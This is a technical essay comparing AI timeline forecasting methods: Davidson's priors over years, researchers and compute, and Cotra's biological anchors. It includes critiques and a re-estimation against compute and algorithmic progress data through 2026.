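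Because the beta model has a long tail, leaving just 10% of the probability beyond 20 orders of magnitude with one virtual success requires a very small median. More virtual successes shorten the tail, but the median stays low. In the limit of infinitely many, the chance per order is constant, and reaching 90% within 20 orders requires a chance of about 11% for each. Half the probability still falls within the first six orders.

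Davidson argues in an appendix that his model's inability to produce a flat curve makes little difference to his results. He compares three curves for one-year trials, all starting in 1956 with the same first-trial probability. At 1/100, his usual model gives 8.9% for AGI by 2036, a constant yearly chance gives 15%, and a flat distribution gives 16%. But 16% is the probability that the flat distribution assigned to 2021 through 2036 in 1956, before any failures. By the end of 2020, 64% of its probability had fallen on years that passed without AGI, so the next 16 years hold 16 of the remaining 36 percentage points, or 44%. At 1/300, the same correction only raises Davidson's 5.3% to 6.8%. The flat curve ends in 2256 at 1/300 but in 2056 at 1/100, which is close enough for the end point to dominate the forecast.

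A log-normal distribution (a bell curve over orders of magnitude) can also express a belief about end points. Davidson mentions it but does not model it. With the same median as Davidson's distribution, about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, and 20% of its probability above 10⁴¹, it gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2036 in the conservative case and 24% in the aggressive one. These are close to the 15% and 28% from the log-uniform distribution, although the bell curve puts 8% below 10²¹ FLOP. A narrower bell curve, with a median of 10³¹ FLOP and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, gives 8% and 36%. Growth in compute matters far more with this curve because it moves training towards the peak.

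Davidson credits Fallenstein and Mennen with identifying a drawback of the bell curve. A normal distribution has such thin tails that, after a long run of failures, the forecaster becomes ever more confident that the next trial will succeed. With a log-normal distribution over compute, the forecaster becomes ever more confident that the next order of magnitude will succeed. Davidson thinks this could be reasonable only if an end point justifies it, and a log-uniform distribution needs the same justification.

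### Is the log scale right for compute?

Davidson argues for proportional steps because he expects similar progress from each doubling of compute and is uncertain over many orders of magnitude. These reasons support measuring compute on a log scale, but not giving each order of magnitude the same probability. His beta model rests on the same reasons and gives later orders of magnitude less probability than earlier ones. To justify a log-uniform distribution, a forecaster also needs a credible upper bound and must have no reason to think the required compute lies nearer one end of the range than the other.

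Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who has written on problems of unknown difficulty, suggests that a distribution expressing deep uncertainty should put no more than about 30% of its probability in any one order of magnitude of difficulty. Even spreads over FLOP and over 1/FLOP both fail this test, because they put 90% in their top and bottom orders respectively. A log-uniform distribution passes if its end points are at least 3.3 orders apart, and a log-normal one passes if its standard deviation is at least 1.3 orders. But Cotton-Barratt also expects a smooth curve, usually with a single peak, whereas Davidson's distribution jumps from zero to 4% per order at 10²¹ FLOP. On this view, the log scale is right, but the sharp edges imply more knowledge than anyone has.

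Forecasters need not expect a single peak if they have distinct ideas about how the task might be done. Thresholds are one reason to have such ideas. If AGI requires a model large enough to learn a particular skill, most of the probability belongs just above the compute needed to learn it, and the orders of magnitude below that deserve almost none. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, combines six hypotheses of this kind, each with its own curve.

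Davidson says he does not literally believe the biological hypotheses that supply the end points. Elsewhere in the report, he warns that a uniform distribution with an arbitrary end point has an arbitrary probability per trial, which then drops suddenly to zero. The reserve softens the drop, but the probability per order of magnitude still depends on a disputed upper end point.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls evolution's compute "just not a relevant fact" because human designers use computation so differently that comparing the totals is uninformative. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He agrees that evolution's compute is a doubtful median estimate, but he considers it relevant and treats estimates of this kind as soft upper bounds.

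If Karnofsky is right, the log-uniform distribution uses the evolution estimate better than the beta model, which makes it the median. But an upper bound doesn't determine how probability is spread below it. If biologists revised their estimate of evolution's compute from 10⁴¹ to 10⁶¹ FLOP, Davidson's conservative forecast for 2036 would fall from 15% to 7%, although nobody had learned anything about AI. Someone who expects AGI to come from a method unrelated to evolution has no reason to accept that change, though someone who thinks the difficulty of evolving intelligence is evidence of how hard it is to build might accept part of it.

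Epoch AI's forecasting tool also starts from an upper bound on the compute required, but derives it from the behaviour of language models rather than from biology. Epoch AI thinks this bound is at most a few orders of magnitude too high as long as language models remain the dominant approach. The tool therefore pulls the whole distribution towards 10²⁵ FLOP, shrinking distances from that point to 5/7 of their length, rather than spreading probability evenly below the bound. If the shrinking applies to orders of magnitude, a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰. The factor of 5/7 is also a judgement, but its effect is easier to see than that of an end point because it moves every estimate by a known amount.

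## How do the biological anchors spread probability over compute?

Cotra also forecasts from a distribution over the compute that advanced AI will need, but she uses a weighted sum of the curves for her six hypotheses, known as the biological anchors, instead of a flat line between two end points. The sum gives the chance that a given amount of compute would have been enough to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She then estimates the year when somebody can afford that amount by forecasting how fast compute will get cheaper, how fast better algorithms will reduce the amount needed, and how much developers will spend.

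### From a brain to a training run

Two of the anchors are based directly on the brain's computation. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra starts from 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure Davidson also used for the computation a brain does in its first thirty years. Cotra then raises the median a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, mainly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes.

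For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, doing about 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She expects researchers to improve on evolution, for example by using smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability, but she does not lower the estimate, partly because it omits other computation, such as simulating the DNA of the earliest animals.

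The other four anchors start from the brain's speed and use a formula for the training run:

Training FLOP = F × H × K P^α

F is the computation the model does per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value for F is 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The last term is the number of such stretches that training requires. It grows with P, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), at a rate Cotra estimates from existing models.

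Cotra works through the example of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. This takes about an hour of play, so H is 3,600. The model is larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with F at 10¹¹ and P at 3 × 10⁹. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the last term is about 6.5 × 10¹⁰, and the run takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which she thinks explains why nobody had done it.

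For a transformative model, three of the four anchors set P from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing neural networks, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. These neural network anchors differ only in H. The genome anchor sets P at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome, on the theory that evolution searched over genomes rather than whole brains. Cotra doubts this anchor because it implies that learning takes too little computation. By the same reasoning, a model that learns video games like a person would have cost less than $3 million, but researchers had tried to build one without success.

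The horizon length H is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, and some researchers told her that this kind of training would account for most of the compute. But a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years. Cotra also considers a mixture in which a fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. No experiment in 2020 could show which value was closer to the truth, and the lower one requires more than 100,000 times as much compute.

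### Which parts are log-uniform?

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Range of horizon lengths | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁷ | not used | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 1 to 32 years | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | not used | 10% |
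| None of these is enough | higher | not used | 10% |

Within each range of horizon lengths, Cotra gives every order of magnitude the same probability. The three neural network ranges each span three orders, from 1 to 10³, 10³ to 10⁶ and 10⁶ to 10⁹ subjective seconds. (Her text gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, which is the median of the medium range.) Equal weights on the three ranges would produce a log-uniform distribution over all nine orders. Cotra instead puts 10% of the neural network probability on each order in the short range, 15% on each in the medium range and 8% on each in the long range. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.

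The compute distributions are not log-uniform. Multiplying uncertain quantities adds their uncertainties on a log scale, and a flat range three orders of magnitude wide has a standard deviation of only 0.9 orders. Model size adds more because it enters the formula twice. A model ten times larger does ten times as much computation per second and has ten times as many parameters, so it needs 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63 times, as much training compute. If model size is uncertain by one order of magnitude, it contributes 1.8 orders by itself, and the resulting distribution is a wide hump with no flat top.

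For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra uses a skewed bell curve over orders of magnitude of compute, with a standard deviation of about five orders. The lifetime curve has its long tail on the high side because training could be far less efficient than childhood learning, while the evolution curve has its long tail on the low side because researchers could be far more efficient than natural selection.

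Cotra sets the weights by estimating how likely it is that each anchor, or one with less compute, would have been enough. She gives 90% to the evolution anchor or a smaller one, 80% to the long horizon or a smaller one, and 35% to the three smallest together. The medium horizon seems most likely to her and gets 30%, which leaves 15% for the long horizon. She defends the 90% by pointing out that AI systems already recognise objects and control movement after far less computation than evolution used to develop those abilities. She could accept a 25% chance that none of the anchors is enough, but not 50%.

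### Ruling out what companies could already afford

The lifetime curve gives a sizeable probability to amounts of compute that companies had already used by 2020. Cotra rules out everything below 10²³ FLOP, about what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft. She also lowers the probability of amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Training runs of that size would have cost between about $1 million and $10 billion, and she argues that if one of them could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it, or would at least be earning a great deal from something close to it.

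The markdown falls evenly on a log scale, from 100% at 10²³ to zero at 10²⁷, so 10²⁵ keeps half its probability. It removes about 30% of the lifetime curve, 10% of the short-horizon curve and less than 5% of each of the others. This raises the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, the figure usually given for that anchor. Cotra then lowers the lifetime anchor's weight by judgement. If its 5% weight already reflects the lost 30%, the weight started at about 7%.

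In Davidson's beta model, every failed order of magnitude of compute since 1956 lowers the chance of success in all later ones, while Cotra's update moves probability from smaller amounts of compute to larger ones. Unlike Davidson's model, Cotra's update also counts evidence about runs that no one had attempted as of 2020, such as one of 10²⁶ FLOP. This argument depends on what companies know and how much they would pay, so the person in isolation since 1956 could not make it.

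Applying Cotra's update to Davidson's log-uniform distribution lowers the forecast for 2036 from 15% to about 9% with conservative spending, and from 28% to about 24% with aggressive spending. The conservative forecast falls further because all the growth it expects lies in the range that Cotra marks down. The update's weak point is its assumption that companies would have recognised the opportunity. Someone who thinks they could easily have missed it should keep more of the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷.

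### A hump compared with a flat line

A simple approximation of Cotra's mixture uses six bell curves over orders of magnitude of compute, each centred on her pre-update median for that anchor, with a standard deviation of 4.5 orders. At this width, her update removes 10% of the short-horizon curve and 33% of the lifetime curve, close to her own figures. The mixture then puts 83.5% of its probability between 10²³ and 10⁴³ FLOP. The table compares it with a log-uniform distribution that puts the same total probability on that range.

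| Compute required (FLOP) | Mixture, per order of magnitude | Log-uniform | Log-uniform after Cotra's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ to 10²⁷ | 1.1% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 10²⁷ to 10³¹ | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| 10³¹ to 10³⁵ | 6.3% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| 10³⁵ to 10³⁹ | 5.7% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| 10³⁹ to 10⁴³ | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.6% |

The mixture peaks in the middle, where the most likely orders of magnitude have only about one and a half times the probability they would have under a flat distribution, because the six curves are wide and their medians span 14 orders. The larger difference is at the low-compute end, where the mixture gives each order about a quarter of the probability that the flat distribution does. About half of that gap comes from the update, and the rest from Cotra's low weight on the lifetime anchor.

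### From FLOP to years

Cotra begins her yearly forecast in 2025, when she expects the largest training run to cost about $1 billion and a dollar to buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That makes a run of 4 × 10²⁶. Three trends then close the distance to the requirement, as Epoch AI summarises them:

- The price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. This gains 0.12 orders a year.
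- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors. At 2.5 years this also gains 0.12 orders a year.
- Spending on the largest run doubles every two years, which gains 0.15 orders a year, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

Cotra spent the least time on the algorithmic trend, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. She started from the same ImageNet study that Davidson used, which found that compute needs halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers could tune their methods to ImageNet but cannot yet test improvements on transformative AI directly.

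Together the trends add about 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. If the United States economy grows by 3% a year, spending reaches its cap around 2042, and the total gain then drops to about 0.25 orders of magnitude a year.

The chance that transformative AI becomes affordable in a particular year is the probability per order of magnitude at that level of compute, multiplied by the orders gained that year. By 2040 the trends reach about 3 × 10³² FLOP in 2020 terms, where the mixture has 6.3% per order:

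6.3% × 0.39 ≈ 2.5%

By 2045 the mixture has 6.5% per order, but the cap on spending has slowed the growth:

6.5% × 0.25 ≈ 1.6%

The later year gets less probability although the requirement is slightly likelier to lie there.

The stand-in gives 22% by 2036 and 49% by 2050. Cotra's own model gave 18% by 2036 and, in Epoch AI's tabulation, about 47% by 2050. The stand-in runs slightly high partly because it ignores the limits on algorithmic progress. Grilo and Holm (2022), in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, collected the three versions that Cotra published:

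| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The outer columns are the most extreme views Cotra found plausible, not the ends of a confidence interval. Her spreadsheet puts the median at 2052 or 2053, which she rounded to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that her 2020 estimate was a roughly 15% chance by 2036. She also thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and its long-term ones too low, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

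### What moves the date

The anchors take up most of Cotra's report, but changing their weights or widths has surprisingly little effect. The table uses the stand-in with the same trends in price, algorithms and spending, and keeps 10% for "none of these" unless it gives another figure.

| Version of the distribution | By 2036 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's weights | 22% | 49% |
| Equal weights on all six anchors | 25% | 50% |
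| Medium horizon only | 18% | 51% |
| Short horizon only | 39% | 73% |
| Long horizon only | 5% | 25% |
| Standard deviation of 3 orders, not 4.5 | 19% | 52% |
| 25% for "none of these" | 18% | 41% |
| 50% for "none of these" | 12% | 27% |
| Log-uniform, 10²³ to 10⁴³ | 33% | 51% |
| Log-uniform after Cotra's update | 27% | 48% |

Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the middle anchor barely changes the model's results, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. The predicted date moves a lot only if a forecaster puts nearly all the weight on the high or low anchors, or doubts the anchors as a whole. A log-uniform distribution over compute gives almost the same chance of transformative AI by 2050, but a noticeably higher chance by 2036.

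The trends matter more. The stand-in's median moves from 2050 to about 2042 if algorithms improve twice as fast as Cotra assumes, and to about 2073 if they don't improve at all. Barnett points out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) that Cotra spent most of her time on the compute distribution and relatively little on these trends. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, adapted the model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and got a median of 2036. He also argued that the model is overconfident because it uses a single number for each trend instead of a range.

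The result also depends on how Cotra combines the anchors. David Roodman, who reviewed her draft in April 2020, objected that averaging the curves discards information. He argues in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* that if all the frameworks measure the same quantity, a Bayesian should multiply their curves together and rescale the result. For the six bell curves, this gives a much narrower curve, centred near 10³⁴ FLOP with a standard deviation of 1.8 orders of magnitude. The chance by 2036 drops to about 3%, and the chance by 2050 rises to 66%.

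Commenters on the review replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses, so averaging is correct. A short horizon and a long one cannot both describe the first transformative model, and multiplying their curves favours amounts of compute that neither hypothesis predicts. The commenters have the better argument for the three horizon lengths. Their argument is weaker for the lifetime and evolution anchors, which both use biology to estimate how hard intelligence is to produce. Roodman preferred a single framework that models learning over a lifetime and over evolution together.

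### Does transformative AI have a compute requirement?

The calculation assumes that some amount of compute would be enough and that biology is evidence of how much. Yudkowsky rejects both ideas in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, which Scott Alexander summarises in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). In Alexander's retelling, Yudkowsky objects to the evolution estimate because people and natural selection use computation too differently to compare, and the same objection applies equally to estimates based on the brain. Yudkowsky also expects a change of paradigm that no steady trend in algorithmic efficiency would capture. He argues that if the current approach would take until the 2050s, people would look for a better one and probably find it first.

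The first part of this objection would shift the model's median year by about a decade. If the true requirements were a thousand times lower than all six of Cotra's medians, the stand-in's median year would move to the early 2040s, and if they were a thousand times higher, to the early 2060s. Because compute grows exponentially, very large errors in the requirement produce only moderate errors in the date. The second part is more serious, because a new method could make the old requirement irrelevant in a single step.

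Cotra's Part 4 treats breakthroughs separately from steady progress. A breakthrough can make a requirement that was impossibly large in 2020 feasible, so the 10% for "none of these" can shrink with time. But if a breakthrough made an already feasible requirement a million times smaller, the model would capture it only through the steady trend. More broadly, she says the model estimates when one route to transformative AI, training a single very large model, will become feasible. A faster route would get there sooner, so the forecast is something like a soft upper limit on the date.

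Karnofsky's main defence, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, is that the method is useful for setting limits, even though he agrees with critics about most of its specific weaknesses. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he argues that most of the criticism attacks assumptions about how AI will develop that Cotra did not make. If the method is used to set limits, Yudkowsky's paradigm shift is no objection, because it would only bring the date forward. But this defence relies more heavily on the anchors that require the most compute, because the upper limit depends on them.

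Two other critics dispute that limit. Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) gives reasons to doubt that the architectures of 2022 would scale to AGI. It also argues that nobody knows how to describe a set of architectures that includes one capable of AGI and is small enough to search. Evolution had such a set, the genomes that build brains. Researchers who tried to copy evolution might choose a set that leaves out the right design or is too large to search, and then even 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough.

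Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that Cotra counts only the computation inside animals' nervous systems and leaves out the environment they evolved in. Cotra thought it likely that running the model would take more computation than running its environment, but she was not confident. Sempere finds this too weak a basis for an upper limit, though he finds the assumption reasonable for the other anchors, which assume training environments like those in use today.

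Sempere's point hardly affects dates before 2050, because the evolution anchor contributes only about one percentage point of the 49% probability by then. It matters for the claim that some anchor is 90% likely to be enough, which Lin's argument also challenges. Raising the probability of "none of these" from 10% to 50% cuts the chance by 2036 from 22% to 12%. It also caps the total at 50%, so the forecast no longer has a median year in this century. One commenter on Lin's review thought even 5% was generous, given the history of AI progress, and concluded that the difference came down to intuition. Cotra's 10% is also a judgement, but the success of AI systems on far less compute than evolution used is some evidence for a low figure.

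Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who thinks Cotra's framework is the best one available, offers a different defense of it in a comment on her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), saying that it does not require compute to be the bottleneck. Someone who thinks data is scarcer can set the compute requirement much higher, then let it fall at the rate at which data collection improves. The arithmetic works, but the FLOP figure would then measure how hard it is to gather data, and the brain and evolution would give no basis for choosing that figure or how fast it should fall. Cotra's anchors are useful only to a forecaster who already believes that more compute, spent on methods like those of 2020, would eventually be enough.

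## Which unit has kept pace with AI progress since 2020?

Davidson and Cotra both forecast how quickly the inputs to AI would grow, and six years of records now exist to check those forecasts against. Growth rates matter for the choice of unit because a faster-growing input means that more trials have already failed and that more are still to come.

### Forecast inputs and the record

GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run since then, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 3.2 orders of magnitude more. It also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Davidson's conservative case allowed 3.3 orders by 2036, so nearly all the growth he allowed for sixteen years happened in five. His aggressive case allowed 6.3 orders, or about two by 2025 at a steady pace.

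Cotra came much closer. She expected a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, but she reached that figure through two errors that roughly cancelled. Her budget of $1 billion was probably too high, and her estimate of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar was too low. In 2022 she raised that estimate to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. At that rate, Grok 4's compute would have cost about $130 million, though real projects rarely get the best price for every chip.

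Three corrections account for her tenfold revision. A newer NVIDIA chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using about half of their chips' capacity instead of a third. Together these multiply to a factor of 6 to 13. Most of the revision therefore corrected the starting level and is weak evidence of how fast prices will fall.

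Her forecast for algorithms, that compute needs would halve every two to three and a half years, was much further off. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three more recent estimates for language models, which amount to halving times of six to eight months. Epoch AI estimates a halving every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei estimates a fourfold gain each year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate a threefold gain each year.

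Davidson's assumption about growth in the number of researchers has held up best. He used 11% a year, and the counts of papers and authors discussed earlier imply between 9% and 17%.

### What tournament forecasters expected

Two years after Cotra, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast several of the same inputs. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts on existential risk and related subjects and 80 were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's assumptions.

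| Input | Cotra or Davidson | Tournament superforecasters | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 (Cotra) | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 (Cotra, 2020) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | above 3.8 × 10¹⁸ by 2023 |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 (Cotra) | $35 million in 2024 | roughly $130 million in 2025, at Cotra's 2022 price |
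| Time for algorithms to halve compute needs | 2 to 3.5 years (Cotra) | 1.6 years | 6 to 8 months |
| Yearly growth in researchers | 11% (Davidson) | no question asked | 9% to 17% |

The tournament's figure for the largest training run combines its forecasts of spending and the price of compute. The superforecasters also expected the price of compute to halve only every 4.1 years and spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years. At those rates, the compute used in the largest run would grow tenfold about every nine years. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, it grew tenfold about every year and a half.

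When Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and kept her distribution of compute requirements, the median year for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the chance of it by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Their most aggressive answers gave 32% and their most conservative 7%. Their forecast of slow spending growth delayed the date more than any other input. Hadshar wrote that by 2023 the most expensive training run had already passed the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024, and that the price of compute was outside their 90% interval.

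Some of the gap comes from the tournament's questions. Its forecasters predicted a chip's retail price on release, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get. The tournament also measured algorithmic progress on ImageNet, where the superforecasters were more accurate than Cotra because, unlike her, they did not adjust the figure towards slower progress.

The superforecasters did not accept the model that Hadshar ran on their answers. Asked directly, their median chance of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model's output was 35%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, yet in the same survey they gave such growth only a 3% chance by 2100, a lower figure for a later date. The 2090 median therefore shows what their input forecasts imply for someone who accepts Cotra's anchors, which very few of them did.

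### What the retrospectives blame

By 2026, most people who forecast AI thought a median of 2050 looked late. In a February 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten traced the error almost entirely to algorithms. The retrospective drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the assumptions of Cotra and of Davidson's later work with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Algorithms improved threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold, which accounts for about three quarters of the underestimate on a log scale.

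The post attributes the error to the choice of benchmark. The ImageNet study that Cotra relied on used the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as its target. Later work found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten depending on how hard the target is. AlexNet's performance was an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the large savings in reaching it. More savings remain to be found for hard targets, such as the performance of the most capable language models.

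The stand-in for Cotra's mixture somewhat supports this diagnosis. Setting algorithmic progress to threefold a year from 2020 onwards, with nothing else changed, moves its median from 2050 to the mid-2030s. Crox made a similar correction to Davidson's 2023 model, which also lets AI systems speed up AI research. With Epoch AI's figures, the model gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

Correcting one number in hindsight does not show that the model would have been right in 2020, though. A forecaster who had found a rate of threefold a year and a median in the 2030s might have doubted the result and adjusted something else. Astral Codex Ten also concedes that progress sped up around 2024, when developers began letting AIs reason for longer before answering. Cotra's model did not measure this extra computation because it happens while the AI is running. The post considers this effect too small to explain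 the error. It also judges that Yudkowsky's case for dates before 2050 was basically right. He expected that either deep learning would pay off quickly or someone would find a new paradigm first, and in the post's view it was deep learning.

Before Cotra, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made forecasts by comparing computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). They were estimating the compute needed to run a mind, whereas Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each used brain operations per second to predict AGI in the late 2020s, which many forecasters now find more plausible than 2050. But Moravec used the same unit in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 to predict it in 2040. Because the unit gave dates thirty years apart, the two forecasts that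 now look plausible are weak evidence for it.

### The same formulas from the end of 2026

Both models can start again from the latest data. The results below are new calculations that neither author has published. They depend on the judgement that nobody had built AGI, as Davidson defines it, by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met its standard for an employee. That is only one employer's test, but forecasters with very different views also place the milestone in the future. In a debate introduced by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. The results don't apply if current systems already meet Davidson's definition.

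The calendar count now has 70 failures and ten years left:

10/(299 + 70 + 10) ≈ 2.6%

If the number of researchers grew by 11% a year, the researcher-year figure falls from 7.9% to 5.0%. With growth of 8.8% a year throughout, the lowest rate in the newer counts, the figure is 4.4%, and with 17% it is 6.2%.

The conservative case for compute is out of date. It assumed that the largest training run would reach 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2036, but the largest known run is already at 5 × 10²⁶, less than a tenth of an order of magnitude below that. For this remaining growth, the formula with X = 5 gives a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036, and the log-uniform distribution gives 0.4%. These figures are low only because they assume that training runs will hardly grow for another ten years. The 7% that Davidson gave to this case in 2020 was the chance of AGI by 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training runs have already covered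 nearly all of the range up to that point.

The fivefold yearly growth cannot continue until 2036 either. It would add seven orders of magnitude, and the last run would cost about $80 trillion even if prices kept halving every 2.5 years. A more realistic rate is the growth in the supply of AI chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Ten years at that rate would add four orders of magnitude, while Davidson's aggressive case would add 3.1 from today's record.

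The log-uniform distribution between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, with the 20% reserve, has now used 5.7 of its 20 orders. Each remaining order holds 5.2% of the probability:

0.8 × 3.1/(20 − 0.8 × 5.7) ≈ 16%

With four more orders the result is 21%.

Cotra's model also counts algorithmic progress. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. Her trends would have reached only about 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026. The stand-in put 15% of its probability on requirements up to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that 15% now has to move to larger requirements.

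| Model | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | Seen from the end of 2026, with the authors' growth rates | Seen from the end of 2026, with recent growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years | 7.9% | 5.0% | 4.4% to 6.2% |
| Compute, counted from 1956 (X = 5) | 13% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| Compute, log-uniform | 28% | 16% | 21% |
| Biological anchors (transformative AI) | 22% | 27% | 61% |

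The compute rows use the aggressive spending case in the first two columns of figures and growth of 2.5-fold a year in the last. For the biological anchors, the last column also assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year until 2036, ignoring Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. Under these assumptions, the median is about the end of 2034.

The highest figure was about seven times the lowest when calculated from 2020, and is more than twenty times the lowest when calculated from 2026 with recent growth rates. The rows that ignore algorithmic progress have all fallen, because the deadline is closer and more trials have failed. The anchors have risen because better algorithms have moved the effective size of training runs towards the range where Cotra placed most of the probability. Reading the ends of the log-uniform distribution as requirements for 2020 algorithms gives 53% in the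 last column, so most of the gap between the last two rows depends on whether the forecaster counts algorithmic progress.

The absence of AGI so far is only weak evidence for any of these five models over the others, because all of them gave at least an 85% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2026. In 2020 the calendar count gave a 1.6% chance that it would. Given the growth that then occurred, the researcher-year count gave 3.2%, the compute count from 1956 gave 6.7%, and the log-uniform distribution and the anchors gave about 14% and 15%. A forecaster who began with equal trust in the calendar count and the anchors should now weight them about 54 to 46.

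### Task horizons against date, compute and research

Current forecasts rely less on priors, but forecasters still face the same choice of axis. Many forecasts start from a measurement by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon has risen in roughly a straight line on a log scale, so a forecaster can extend the line to a horizon long enough for some milestone. To do this, the forecaster has to choose what the horizontal axis measures.

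The simplest unit is calendar time. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019. Extending that trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 because recent progress looked faster. In March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous leader, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. At face value, this is a doubling every two months. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the horizon might have barely changed, and METR had few tasks long enough to narrow the interval. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result for the next leading model, Claude Mythos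 Preview, as "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

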